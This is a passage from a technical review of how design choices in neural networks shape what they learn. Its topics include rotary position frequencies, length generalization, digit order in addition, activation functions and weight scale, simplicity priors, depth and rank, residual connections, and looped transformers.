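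The test used sequences of 4,096 noisy tokens in which an underlying value stayed constant within each block of B tokens, so B set the width W. A small transformer had to predict the token 16 places back. As B rose from 32 to 2,048, the average frequency in use fell roughly as 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B. The network and the task stayed the same, so the fall in frequency came from the data.

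In another experiment, Wu and colleagues used training data that fit two rules. Each sequence had eight item-label pairs followed by a query, whose answer was the label of the pair just past the middle. A model could learn either "look near the middle" or "look back seven places". On sequences of sixteen pairs, the label near the middle is fifteen places back, but the trained model still looked back seven. When they halved every rotary frequency at test time, without changing the weights, the model attended towards the middle instead.

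Engineers use this rescaling, called position interpolation, to run models on texts longer than those in training. It works when the important distances grow with the length of the text. Wu and colleagues find that natural language roughly fits this description, but a list of arithmetic problems does not, because each problem stays the same size however long the list is. They gave such lists to Llama-2-7B, which has a context of 4,096 tokens. Without interpolation, the model did well up to that length and failed beyond it. Interpolation let it answer some problems in longer lists but made it less accurate on lists that fit within its original context.

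Models can also learn the frequencies. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) made the 32 frequencies trainable in language models of 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. They changed in much the same way at every model size, whereas Tancik and colleagues had found that trainable Fourier frequencies barely moved. Training drove the slowest frequencies almost to zero, which makes their part of the attention score nearly independent of distance. The gain was small. At the largest size, ordinary rotary encoding needed 3.4% more compute to match the result.

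One learned wave carried most of the positional signal. Its wavelength was about 2.2 times the training length, so inside the training window it was in its negative half-cycle and lowered the scores of other tokens. At longer distances, where nothing in training had constrained it, the wave turned positive and raised the scores of distant tokens, and the models deteriorated more sharply than ordinary rotary models. Rescaling this one frequency prevented the collapse.

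Researchers disagree about what the slow frequencies do. In the strongest previous-token head of the language model Qwen3-4B, *Chimera* (2026) finds that fast pairs pick out nearby positions and slow pairs match content at any distance. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) supports this division by showing that limiting a head to certain frequencies changes whether it succeeds on positional or content tasks. Wu and colleagues object that a slow wave still carries coarse information about distance. The learned frequencies fit both accounts, since most slow ones stopped tracking position but one tracked it over the whole window.

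The frequencies a model uses depend on its positional encoding as well as its training data. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) compares rotary encoding with a variant called PoPE in language models trained on the same text. The rotary model used a sparse set of frequencies and avoided the highest ones, while the PoPE model used a broader set that included them.

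### What a model can express and what it learns

An encoding can change which functions a model can compute, or only which of those functions training tends to find. The ALiBi head's failure at K = 2 is a limit on what it can compute, because no setting of a distance penalty favours the second-nearest token. Most of the other differences between encodings affect only which functions training tends to find.

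Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a model without positional encoding can reproduce both absolute and relative schemes. In practice, its attention patterns after training most resembled those of a model using T5's table. It also learns more slowly. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, explain the slower learning with a sequence of identical tokens. Attention averages vectors, and any average of identical vectors is the same vector, so without an encoding all positions look alike and the query and key weights receive no gradient. Token vectors start out small and nearly equal, so real text is close to this case early in training. Rotary encoding gives each head a positional signal from the first training step.

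They then trained a model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens with rotary encoding and 2 billion more without it, a method they call DroPE. On texts of the training length, the model predicted as well as one that kept rotary encoding throughout, and better than one that never had it. The table shows how often each model retrieved facts hidden in texts of twice the training length.

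| Model | Several keys | One key among others | All values of one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rotary, frequencies rescaled (NTK) | 21.1% | 19.4% | 16.5% |
| ALiBi | 5.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| No encoding | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| Rotary, then none (DroPE) | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

Rotary and DroPE models that perform equally well at the training length can therefore behave very differently on longer inputs. DroPE also works on existing models. Gelberg and colleagues removed the positional encoding from a 360-million-parameter model, and it recovered over 95% of its original performance after further training on less than 1% of the number of tokens used in its original training.

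*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) provides a broader test of the gap between what transformers can express and what they learn. It checks seven theories of what transformers can do against results on 19 tasks. Under one theory, based on a class of circuits that can simulate transformers, transformers might be able to express 17 of these tasks. Small transformers learned only eight, even when training and test sequences had the same length.

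In the length generalization experiments, models were trained on inputs of up to 32 symbols and tested on up to 256, with nine positional encodings, three model sizes and five random seeds. Different tasks needed different encodings. On two tasks that involve matching brackets to a limited depth, no encoding produced a model that generalized to the longer strings, even though a transformer that works at every length provably exists and models trained and tested at the same length did well.

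Theories can fill this gap by assuming that the learner prefers some solutions over others. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that transformers with learned absolute encodings can generalize to longer inputs on a rich family of problems. Their idealized learner chooses among the models that fit the data partly by penalizing large weights. The proof therefore assumes a simplicity bias, and it is an empirical question whether gradient descent has the same bias.

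### Digit order and tokens

The order in which a model writes its answer can also change the function it has to learn. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) include four-digit addition in two formats among their test tasks, and note that the reversed format, where every number starts with its units digit, is easier to learn. In one of their examples, 1009 + 1092 = 2101 becomes 9001 + 2901 = 1012.

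In the reversed format, the model adds in the order that children learn at school:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 + 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 0 + 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 |

The model never has to work out a long chain of carries, because it can infer the last carry from the previous column. If that column contained digits a and b and the model wrote s, there was a carry exactly when a + b > s. For example, if the tens column contained 0 and 9 and the model wrote 0, there was a carry because 0 + 9 > 0. Each new digit therefore depends on at most five earlier tokens: the two digits in its own column and a, b and s from the previous one.

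In the normal format, the model writes the thousands digit first, and that digit can depend on all eight input digits. For example, 2745 + 1254 = 3999, but 2745 + 1255 = 4000. Such long dependencies are rare. With random digits, a rule that uses only the thousands and hundreds columns gets the first digit right about 95% of the time. In the normal format, a simple approximate rule therefore fits all but a small share of the examples. Both formats describe the same sums, so the reversal changes only which function of the preceding tokens is simple.

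Reversing the digits does not solve the problem of length, because the distance to the digits the model must add still depends on how long the numbers are. Suppose both numbers have n digits, with one token for the plus sign and one before the answer. When the model is about to write a digit, the two digits it must add are n and 2n + 1 places back. These offsets are 4 and 9 for four-digit numbers, but 8 and 17 for eight-digit numbers. A rotary model that has learned the first pair of offsets attends to the wrong positions on longer numbers. Altabaa and colleagues found that binary addition did not generalize to longer inputs with any of their encodings, although their models also did poorly on it at the training lengths.

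Tokenization can hide a number's digits completely. If a tokenizer turns each four-digit string into a single token, there are 10,000 tokens and 100 million ordered pairs to add. The tokens' vectors start out random, so before training 1009 is no closer to 1010 than to 7352. With one token per digit, column addition has only 200 cases, because there are 100 ordered pairs of digits, each with or without a carry.

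### Patches and embeddings in time-series models

Designers of forecasting models face the same choice for numbers that vary continuously. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared two models trained on broad collections of time series. Chronos sorts each value into one of many bins and treats the bins as tokens. Chronos-Bolt, its successor, groups values into patches, usually of 16, and uses a small network to turn each patch into a vector. Its designers tested their changes on standard benchmarks, but other researchers later found that Chronos forecasts chaotic systems better.

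Patches strengthen the preference for low frequencies. On signals made of a slow and a fast wave, Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 values largely missed the fast wave, while a version with patches of one value captured it better. Yu and colleagues trace this to the embedding, which puts slow and fast patches in nearly perpendicular directions in the model's internal space. Attention then aligns mostly with the slow ones. The preference for low frequencies is useful when the fast part is noise. When they added outliers to a sine wave, the version with patches of one value did better with few outliers, but the larger patches filtered the noise better as the number of outliers grew.

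Putting numbers into bins changes which values a model represents as similar. Chronos gives each bin a vector that starts out random, and training only partly recovers the order of the numbers, so the model exaggerates small differences. Its attention concentrates on the closest matches in the past, which helps it continue a repeated pattern and forecast fine detail on top of a large trend. Chronos-Bolt uses a continuous embedding that maps small numbers to short vectors, so it handles stretches of a series near zero poorly when other stretches are far from zero.

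The training loss also adds a bias. Given a random series that jumps between 0 and 1, a model trained on squared error predicts values near the mean. Chronos, which is trained to assign a probability to each bin, tends to predict 0 or 1. Chronos and Chronos-Bolt differ in both loss and embedding, so comparing their forecasts does not isolate the effect of either.

Binning also limits what a model can express, because two values in the same bin become the same token and no later layer can tell them apart. Larger patches mainly change which patterns the model is biased towards, because a patch of 16 values fits into a longer vector without losing information.

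## Activation functions and the scale of the weights

The activation function and the size of the weights also affect a network's bias towards simple functions, even when the input encoding stays the same. Their effect is present before training, so researchers can study it by sampling random weights, the method they use to estimate the prior over functions.

### What random networks compute

In their 2024 study of random networks, Teney and colleagues used networks that take two numbers and return one, so that they could display each function as a greyscale picture. For each architecture, they followed these steps:

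1. Draw every bias uniformly between −1 and 1, and every weight uniformly between −s and s, where s = α√(6/(n_in + n_out)). Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of units on either side of the layer. Setting α = 1 gives a standard range for the start of training, and raising α makes the weights larger.
2. Evaluate the network at 64 × 64 evenly spaced points, with both inputs running from −1 to 1.
3. Score the resulting 4,096 numbers in three ways: by average frequency, by average polynomial order, and by Lempel-Ziv complexity after rounding the values to ten levels.
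4. Repeat with new weights and average the scores.

Drawing the weights from a bell curve or a long-tailed distribution gave similar results.

Almost every random ReLU network computed a simple function, at every depth and weight scale in the study. GELU and Swish, smooth relatives of the ReLU that many language models use, behaved almost the same way, though complexity rose slightly as the weights grew. But larger weights and extra layers each made the functions much more complex when the activation function was tanh (an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1), a Gaussian bump or a sine wave.

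ReLU is different because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive number c. If we multiply all the weights of an L-layer network by c and leave the biases alone, the output is c^L times that of a network with the original weights and smaller biases (divided by c in the first layer, c² in the second, and so on). Multiplying the output by a constant adds no detail to the function. Shrinking the biases doesn't add any either, because a ReLU network with no biases is linear along every ray from the origin.

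Tanh has no such symmetry. As x goes from −1 to 1, tanh(x) rises gradually from −0.76 to 0.76, but tanh(10x) rises by the same amount between −0.1 and 0.1 and is nearly flat elsewhere, so the unit acts like a switch. Units in the next layer add up many of these switches, which flip at different values of x, and flip back and forth themselves as that sum changes. With sine units, as in SIREN, larger weights create higher frequencies.

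Width had no effect on complexity because the weight range shrinks as width grows. In a layer with n units on each side and α = 1, each weight has a variance of 1/n, so the sum of n contributions has about the same spread whether n is 50 or 5,000. Extra units let a trained network represent more functions, but they do not change the kind of function that random weights usually produce. Widening a tanh network without shrinking its weights would in effect raise the weight scale and make the functions more complex.

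The weight scale can also change during training. When Teney and colleagues trained networks to reproduce a photograph, the average size of the weights barely changed, but a growing share became very large. They then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. The shuffled ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, but the shuffled tanh, Gaussian and sine networks still computed more complex functions than before training. A ReLU network therefore stores what it has learned in the exact arrangement of its weights, while the others store part of it in the weights' sizes. Training can change a tanh network's bias towards simple functions, unless something like layer normalization holds the internal values at a fixed scale.

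### A task that needs a complex function

A strong simplicity bias is a disadvantage when the correct function is complex. Teney and colleagues tested this with modular arithmetic, using M = 10, 7 and 4. Each input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label was 1 if the remainder when their sum was divided by M was at most M/2. The label changes more often when M is smaller, because raising one of the numbers through its 16 values takes the remainder through 1.6 cycles when M = 10, about 2.3 when M = 7, and 4 when M = 4.

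Four-layer ReLU networks solved only the M = 10 version. On the other two, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. The researchers then tried tanh, Gaussian and sine networks, and multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. This has the same effect on complexity as larger weights, without changing the weights that gradient descent has to work with. With a well-chosen constant, some of these networks learned all three versions. For the Gaussian networks, the best constant rose as M fell. (The same adjustment affects whether a network relies on an easy colour cue or a harder digit when both predict the label.)

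Some activation functions did not work even with the best constant. Two networks can produce functions that are similarly complex but look quite different, and a single score does not capture the difference. Knowing that an architecture favours the right level of complexity is therefore useful, but it does not guarantee that the architecture will generalize.

### Text from an untrained GPT-2

Teney and colleagues looked for the same effects in GPT-2, a transformer from OpenAI. They drew random weights from the model's usual starting distribution, gave it one random token, and generated 100 more by always taking the token with the highest score. They did this 1,000 times with new weights and averaged the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the sequences.

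The standard GPT-2 model, untrained, produced relatively simple sequences that compressed well. By comparison, 100 tokens chosen at random from its vocabulary of about 50,000 would contain no repeats about nine times in ten. Replacing the model's GELUs with ReLUs made the sequences simpler, and replacing them with tanh or sine made them more complex. With Gaussian activations, the sequences were simple at first. Increasing the scaling factor in layer normalization, which makes the activation function's inputs larger, made them more complex than those from most of the alternatives.

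These results mostly match those for small networks, though the tanh and sine curves had bumps that the researchers could not explain. The evidence is less direct because the score describes a sequence the model builds from its own output, not the function from context to next token. The comparison between activation functions is more informative than the simplicity of the standard model's output, since every version generated text in the same way.

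### Weakening the bias on purpose

ReLU networks have a strong simplicity bias and generalize well, but this does not prove that the bias causes the generalization. A good test would weaken the bias and change nothing else. That is hard to do with ReLU networks because changing the weight scale barely affects them, so Mingard and colleagues used deep tanh networks instead.

Such networks have two regimes. In the ordered regime, the weights are small and two different inputs become more alike with each layer. In the chaotic regime, the weights are large and even similar inputs drift apart, until their representations in the final layers are unrelated. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the study, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) worked out the extreme case, in which the width, the depth and the weight scale all go to infinity. The outputs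 for any two different inputs are then uncorrelated. For functions of seven bits, each of the 128 outputs is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every function has the same probability, 2^(−128), and there is no simplicity bias.

Mingard and colleagues used networks with 10 layers of 40 units and varied the weight scale, σ_w, from 1 to 8. For each setting, they drew 10^8 random networks and recorded which function of seven bits each one computed. At σ_w = 1, the prior over functions, P(f), was almost the same as for a ReLU network. The simplicity bias weakened as σ_w increased.

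They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, stopped as soon as a network got all 64 right, and tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made many more mistakes than those with σ_w = 1. The functions learned at σ_w = 8 were typically more complex than the target, while the most common function learned at σ_w = 1 was typically simpler. On very complex targets, both did badly.

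This is surprising because a network with σ_w = 8 still appears to have an enormous simplicity bias. The 2^128 functions have an average probability of about 3 × 10^(−39), and Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest ones are about 10^25 times more likely than that.

They had to estimate this figure because 10^25 times the average is only about 3 × 10^(−14), and 10^8 random draws would almost certainly miss a function that rare. They divided the total probability at each level of complexity by the estimated number of functions at that level, then extended the trend to the simplest functions. They call this approximation "rather crude". For functions of five bits, of which there are only about 4 billion, random draws did reach the simplest functions, and the total probability at each level also rose exponentially with complexity.

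### Why a large bias can be too small

This happens because the total probability at complexity K, P(K), depends on both the slope of the prior, a, and the large number of complex functions. Together they make P(K) scale as 2^((1−a)K).

For example, if a = 0.8, each function with K = 50 is 2^40 (about a trillion) times more likely than each function with K = 100. But there are 2^50 times as many functions with K = 100, so a random network is 2^10 (about 1,000) times more likely to compute a function with K = 100 than one with K = 50.

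| Slope a | One function at K = 50 compared with one at K = 100 | All functions at K = 100 compared with all at K = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10^18 times more likely | 1,000 times less likely |
| 1 | 10^15 times more likely | equally likely |
| 0.8 | 10^12 times more likely | 1,000 times more likely |
| 0 | equally likely | 10^15 times more likely |

The numbers in this table illustrate the arithmetic and do not come from an experiment. Mingard and colleagues found that P(K) is nearly flat at σ_w = 1, as it would be with a = 1, and rises steeply towards complex functions at σ_w = 8. Their estimate of 10^25, which is about 2^83, allows a rough guess at the slope for σ_w = 8. Dividing 83 by the roughly 120 bits between the simplest and most complex functions gives a slope of about 0.7. The Lempel-Ziv measure stretches the complex end of the scale, so a slope fitted to their data would differ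 somewhat.

In the first and third rows of the table, each simple function is vastly more likely than each complex one, but the more likely group overall is simple functions in one row and complex functions in the other. A modest change in the slope is enough to reverse the outcome. An argument that training will produce something simple therefore has to account for how many complex solutions there are, as well as how much more likely a simple solution is than any particular complex one.

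Training data can make up for a weak bias, and similar arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much is needed. A random function has a one in two chance of matching each training example, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining random functions. At σ_w = 8, each of the simplest functions has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14), or 2^(−45). If one of them is the target, it outweighs the random functions that still fit after about 45 examples. At σ_w = 1, the prior closely follows a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1%, so about seven examples would be enough. This estimate is consistent with the experiments, in which more training examples helped networks with large σ_w more than those with σ_w = 1.

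Another experiment shows that the strongly biased network generalizes well even when complex functions are available to it. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 100 of the 128 inputs and threw out every solution above some maximum complexity. They did the same for a learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. Every learner did best when the maximum equalled the complexity of the target. As they raised the maximum further, the random learner's errors increased steadily, but those of the σ_w = 1 network barely changed because it already strongly favoured simple functions.

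### How far the result extends

The pattern also appears on images. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 5,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. On both datasets, larger weights led to more errors on new images. Random networks with larger weights also computed more complex functions, judging by how often a small change to an image changed the network's answer. When they gave 25% or 50% of the digits random labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of networks more strongly biased towards simple functions shrank. They could not calculate P(f) in full for image networks, so the argument for images relies on the similarity to the seven-bit results.

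Mingard and colleagues found it much easier to weaken the bias than to strengthen it. Making the weights very small, with σ_w well below 1, gave broadly similar results to σ_w = 1. They suggest that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find even when they were correct.

The slope also describes only an overall trend, and some simple functions are much less likely than it suggests. The earlier version of the study includes a function of five bits whose list of outputs is 1001 repeated eight times. It outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal and ignores the other three. This rule is simple by ordinary standards, but Mingard and colleagues did not see it once in 10^8 random networks, and networks trained on 16 of the 32 inputs did not generalize well on it. The trained networks did learn 0011 repeated eight times, which copies the fourth bit. Checking whether two bits are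 equal is a small version of parity, and on the parity of all five bits the trained networks did worse than guessing. With seven bits and 100 training examples, they learned both rules.

So even when a is close to 1, one has to check how often random networks compute a specific rule, or how readily trained networks learn it.

### Letting the data choose the activation function

The modular arithmetic experiment suggests that different tasks call for different activation functions. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by learning the activation function. They represented it as a chain of straight segments joining about 50 points, which can take almost any shape. An inner loop trained a network with the shape fixed, and an outer loop then moved the points to reduce the network's error on examples that the inner loop had not used. Each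 round started with new random weights and a new split of the data, to avoid tailoring the shape to one network. Finally, they froze the activation function and used it to train new networks from scratch.

Searching for a better activation function hardly helped on four standard image classification datasets. When the search started from a ReLU, it found a function very close to a GELU. When it started from a flat line, it found a wavelet, a short burst of waves, which worked about as well. ReLUs therefore seem close to the best choice for classifying images, though not the only good one. This may be because researchers settled on ReLUs largely because they did well on tasks like these.

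The results changed when the networks had to return the class as a single number, such as 4 or 9 for a handwritten digit. This is a harder function to learn, because a 4 can look a lot like a 9 but the outputs have to be five apart. Learned activation functions now clearly beat ReLUs, and the more accurate networks tended to compute more complex functions, measured by how much the output goes up and down along a straight line between two training examples. There was no such relationship between accuracy and complexity for classification.

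Ordinary networks also struggle with tabular data, often performing worse than decision trees, which divide the data at sharp thresholds, one column at a time. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activation functions closed the gap. Learning a separate function for each column worked even better, and sometimes outperformed the trees. The level of complexity that gave the best accuracy varied between datasets, and ReLU networks did quite well on some of them.

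Learned activation functions helped most on arithmetic. Networks trained on modular addition often show "grokking": they fit the training data long before they start to get new examples right. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function reached good accuracy about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the delay almost disappeared. The learned functions looked like sine waves, which makes sense because the answers in modular addition repeat. However, some of these networks got worse with further training, whereas ReLU networks that had learned to generalize kept their accuracy.

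A single activation function learned on 22 arithmetic and related tasks at once reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs. Functions learned on just one of the tasks averaged 54.0% across all 22, which suggests that much of the benefit carried over to the other tasks.

Complexity explains only part of this. On one of the image datasets, networks with ReLUs and networks with learned activation functions differed in accuracy at the same level of complexity. Because the search optimizes accuracy on new examples, it can find any bias that helps, including biases that no current measure of simplicity captures.

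### Learned activation functions in transformers

In 2026, Teney and colleagues extended the method to transformers. They replaced the GELUs in the feed-forward layers, and in some versions the softmax in attention, with learned functions. To keep the functions from fitting one particular set of weights, they trained several models at once that shared the functions, and tuned the functions on data not used to train the weights. They then froze the functions and trained new models from scratch.

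The improvements were large on simple algorithmic tasks. The new models learned to add four-digit numbers and to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions two to three times faster. On the nested expressions, standard transformers fitted the training data but got some new examples wrong, while the new models got them all right. On several tasks, standard models succeeded or failed depending on the random seed, and the learned activation functions made training much more reliable.

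Tuned activation functions also helped with length generalization, though they did not solve it. The models had to copy a sequence and used ALiBi, the positional encoding that penalizes distance. The researchers trained the weights on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens but tuned the activation functions on sequences of up to 15. On sequences of 16 to 20 tokens, these models copied more accurately than ordinary ALiBi models. Positional encodings and activation functions can therefore both affect whether a model learns a rule that works at longer lengths.

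These gains mostly did not carry over to other tasks. A transformer tuned for one algorithmic task often did worse than a standard one on another, unless the tasks were closely related, such as addition with normal and reversed digits. The earlier study found that activation functions transfer well, but its 22 tasks were much more alike than the 2026 set, which ranged from arithmetic to matching brackets and looking up an item in a list.

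Language gave the opposite result, with small gains that transferred well. On TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by a language model, the learned functions changed the share of tokens predicted correctly by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. Most gains were below one point. Gains were somewhat larger on code than on ordinary text. Functions learned on one language or code dataset worked about as well on the others, whether the models read whole tokens or single characters.

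| | Algorithmic tasks | Language and code |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gains | Large | Small |
| Transfer to other tasks | Poor, except between close relatives | Good |
| Where standard transformers stand | Far from the best design | Close to it |

Almost all of the gains on language came from replacing the GELUs. Even when the search started from a GELU, it found a slightly better function. Learned replacements for the softmax at best matched it, and when the search started from an exact copy of the softmax, it barely changed it. This suggests that small changes to the softmax would not help, though a completely different form of attention still might.

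The models were tiny compared with commercial systems, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that differences between architectures may disappear with more data. Their own results give slight evidence of this, since the advantage on TinyStories was largest early in training and then shrank.

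## Depth, residual connections and normalization

Random tanh networks compute more complex functions when they have more layers, in the sense that the functions have higher frequencies. But when a deep network trains from very small weights, extra layers push it towards simpler functions, in the sense that they have lower rank. These findings are compatible because a function can have both high frequencies and low rank.

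### Depth in random networks

Each layer applies a function to the previous layer's output, and applying the same function repeatedly can multiply its peaks. For example, a tent-shaped function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, three times gives four, and ten times gives 512. Two ReLUs are enough to make a tent, so ten layers of two units can produce 512 peaks. A network with a single hidden layer would need about a thousand units to produce the same function.

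Random ReLU networks almost never do this, because each layer would need precisely set weights to send its output back and forth across the next layer's fold. In the random networks of Teney and colleagues, extra layers did not change complexity with ReLUs and changed it only a little with GELUs, but changed it a lot with tanh, Gaussian and sine units. In untrained GPT-2 models, extra layers magnified the differences between activation functions.

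### Depth and rank in training

The effect of depth on training is easiest to see in a linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. The product of these matrices is also a matrix, so one layer could compute the same function. Extra layers only change how gradient descent learns the function.

Suppose the network should learn the matrix with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). This matrix multiplies the input (1, 1) by 4 and the input (1, −1) by 1. Its rank is two, since both directions affect the output. Let every layer start as the same small multiple of the identity matrix, chosen so that the whole network multiplies any input by 0.001. Let s be the number by which the network currently multiplies one of the two directions, and t the correct number. If the loss is half the squared difference between the network's matrix and the target, then gradient descent with tiny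 steps changes s at the rate

L · s^(2 − 2/L) · (t − s)

where L is the number of layers. With one layer, this is simply t − s, and both directions close their gaps at the same relative speed. With two layers, it is 2s(t − s), so a small s slows its own growth. This happens because the gradient for each layer's weights contains the other layer's weights as a factor. At first, both directions grow exponentially, but the one with t = 4 has four times the growth rate and builds up a huge lead.

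| Layers | Network's matrix when it multiplies (1, 1) by 3.6 | What it multiplies (1, −1) by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.25, 1.35), (1.35, 2.25) | 0.90 |
| 2 | (1.81, 1.79), (1.79, 1.81) | 0.014 |
| 3 | (1.80, 1.80), (1.80, 1.80) | 0.002 |

At this point, the networks with two and three layers respond almost only to the sum of their inputs, so their matrices are close to rank one. With more training they learn the other direction too, and all three networks end with the same matrix.

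The order of learning affects the final result when more than one solution fits the data. Suppose the examples fix only three entries of a two-by-two matrix, with (1, 2) as the first row and 2 as the first entry of the second. A one-layer network never changes the missing entry, because no example depends on it. A two-layer network that starts from very small weights sets it close to 4, the value that gives the matrix rank one. Training stops there because the error is zero, so the deeper network's early preference for low rank determines which of the equally well-fitting solutions it learns.

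### The first escape from the origin

When all the weights of a deep network are zero, the gradient is also zero, but some combinations of small weights would reduce the error. Such a point is called a saddle. A network with very small initial weights stays near this saddle for a while, on a plateau like those Zhang and colleagues studied, until the weights grow quickly in some direction and the error drops. In linear networks, each escape from a saddle adds one to the rank.

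*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result about the first of these escapes in fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Near the origin, multiplying all the weights of an L-layer network by a number λ multiplies its output by λ^L. This lets the paper treat the escape as growth along a fixed direction in weight space, at a speed that depends on the direction, and its theorem describes the fastest one.

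A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions (4 and 1 in the example above), and a rank-one matrix has only one that is not zero. In the fastest escape direction, consider layer number ℓ, counting from the input. The share of its squared singular values that lies outside the largest one is at most

8c / (√ℓ − c), for ℓ > c²

where c depends on the data and the speed of escape. Deeper layers are therefore closer to rank one. The same bound applies to the layer's outputs and to how much the ReLU changes them, so deep layers also act almost linearly. The best escape speed never falls when a network gets deeper, which keeps c from growing.

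The bound is loose. Here c = r√(2 ln r), where r is the size of the data times the size of the initial error gradient, divided by the escape speed. If r is 2, then c is about 2.4, and the bound only falls below 100% at layer 450. In experiments, the effect appears in much earlier layers. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST digits from small weights and saw two plateaus. After the first plateau, every layer had a single dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training.

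The early layers can have a higher rank. In one example, eight points lie evenly around a circle, and the network should raise its output at every other point and lower it at the rest. With rank-one matrices, a three-layer network can escape at a speed of at most about 0.41, but a rank-two first layer allows a speed of 0.5. Wider networks found the rank-two solution more often.

Bantzis and colleagues therefore use a different measure of simplicity, bottleneck rank, which is the smallest k for which the network's function can reduce its input to k numbers and then compute the output from them. They conjecture that bottleneck rank rises from one saddle to the next, as ordinary rank does in linear networks, but their theorem covers only the escape from the first saddle.

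A function can have a low bottleneck rank and a high frequency, or the reverse. A function that returns a single number has a bottleneck rank of at most one, because its output is that one number. Every function in Teney and colleagues' small networks was of this kind, including the ones that looked like noise. A function that copies a hundred inputs to a hundred outputs has a bottleneck rank of 100, although it is linear. Evidence that deep networks favour low rank is therefore not evidence that they favour slowly varying functions.

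### Residual connections

Teney and colleagues found that residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, reduced the complexity of random networks to some of the lowest levels in their study. This happened for every activation function and depth they tested.

A simplified calculation shows why. If each layer just multiplies its input by a number A, then three layers with residual connections multiply it by

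(1 + A₃)(1 + A₂)(1 + A₁) = 1 + (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) + (A₂A₁ + A₃A₁ + A₃A₂) + A₃A₂A₁

Each term is a route through the network that uses some layers and skips the others. With ten layers and every A equal to 0.1, the terms add up to 2.59. Routes that use at most two layers make up 94% of this total, and the route through all ten contributes a ten-billionth. The network therefore behaves mostly like a sum of shallow ones, so it rarely stacks enough non-linear functions to multiply their ups and downs. This depends on each layer making only a small change. If every A were 1, routes that use at most two layers would make up only 5% of the total.

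Residual connections also change the low-rank argument. If each layer in the two-by-two example is the identity plus a small correction, the network's matrix starts close to the identity, which has rank two. Training then never goes through a rank-one stage. The theorem on the first escape does not cover such networks, because their output is not necessarily small when the corrections are small.

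### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer sends its internal vectors through the same block of layers several times. For example, running four layers eight times gives 32 steps of computation with the weights of only four layers. Some recently released models use this design, including large ones. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weights model small enough for a laptop, runs its middle layers three times for every token (Thinking Machines Lab, *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini*, 2026). GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, runs a block of layers twice, though its announcement included no benchmark scores (Maier, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, 2026). Claims that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is also looped were still rumours when Raschka discussed them in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026).

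Reusing layers rules out many functions that separate layers could compute, and it favours functions that apply one rule repeatedly. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) had transformers add 32 three-digit numbers without outputting intermediate steps. A 12-layer model got every sum right, and a single layer run 12 times got 99.6% right. A single layer run once got none right.

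They then trained language models with about a billion parameters, and smaller looped versions, on 250 billion tokens of text. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better. The other columns show average scores in per cent. Closed-book questions test remembered facts. The last column covers simple exercises such as working out d from "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b".

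| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Maths word problems | Simple reasoning exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

The 24-layer model predicts text better and remembers more facts than looped models that do the same amount of computation. But the looped models do better on the reasoning exercises, even with a sixth of the layers. The blocks of layers do not need identical weights to give this advantage in reasoning. When Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a strong penalty that kept each block of four layers similar to the next, it scored 36.4 on the maths problems and 57.2 on the reasoning exercises, and its perplexity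 and memory for facts were no worse. A penalty a tenth as strong lowered the score on the reasoning exercises to 42.5.

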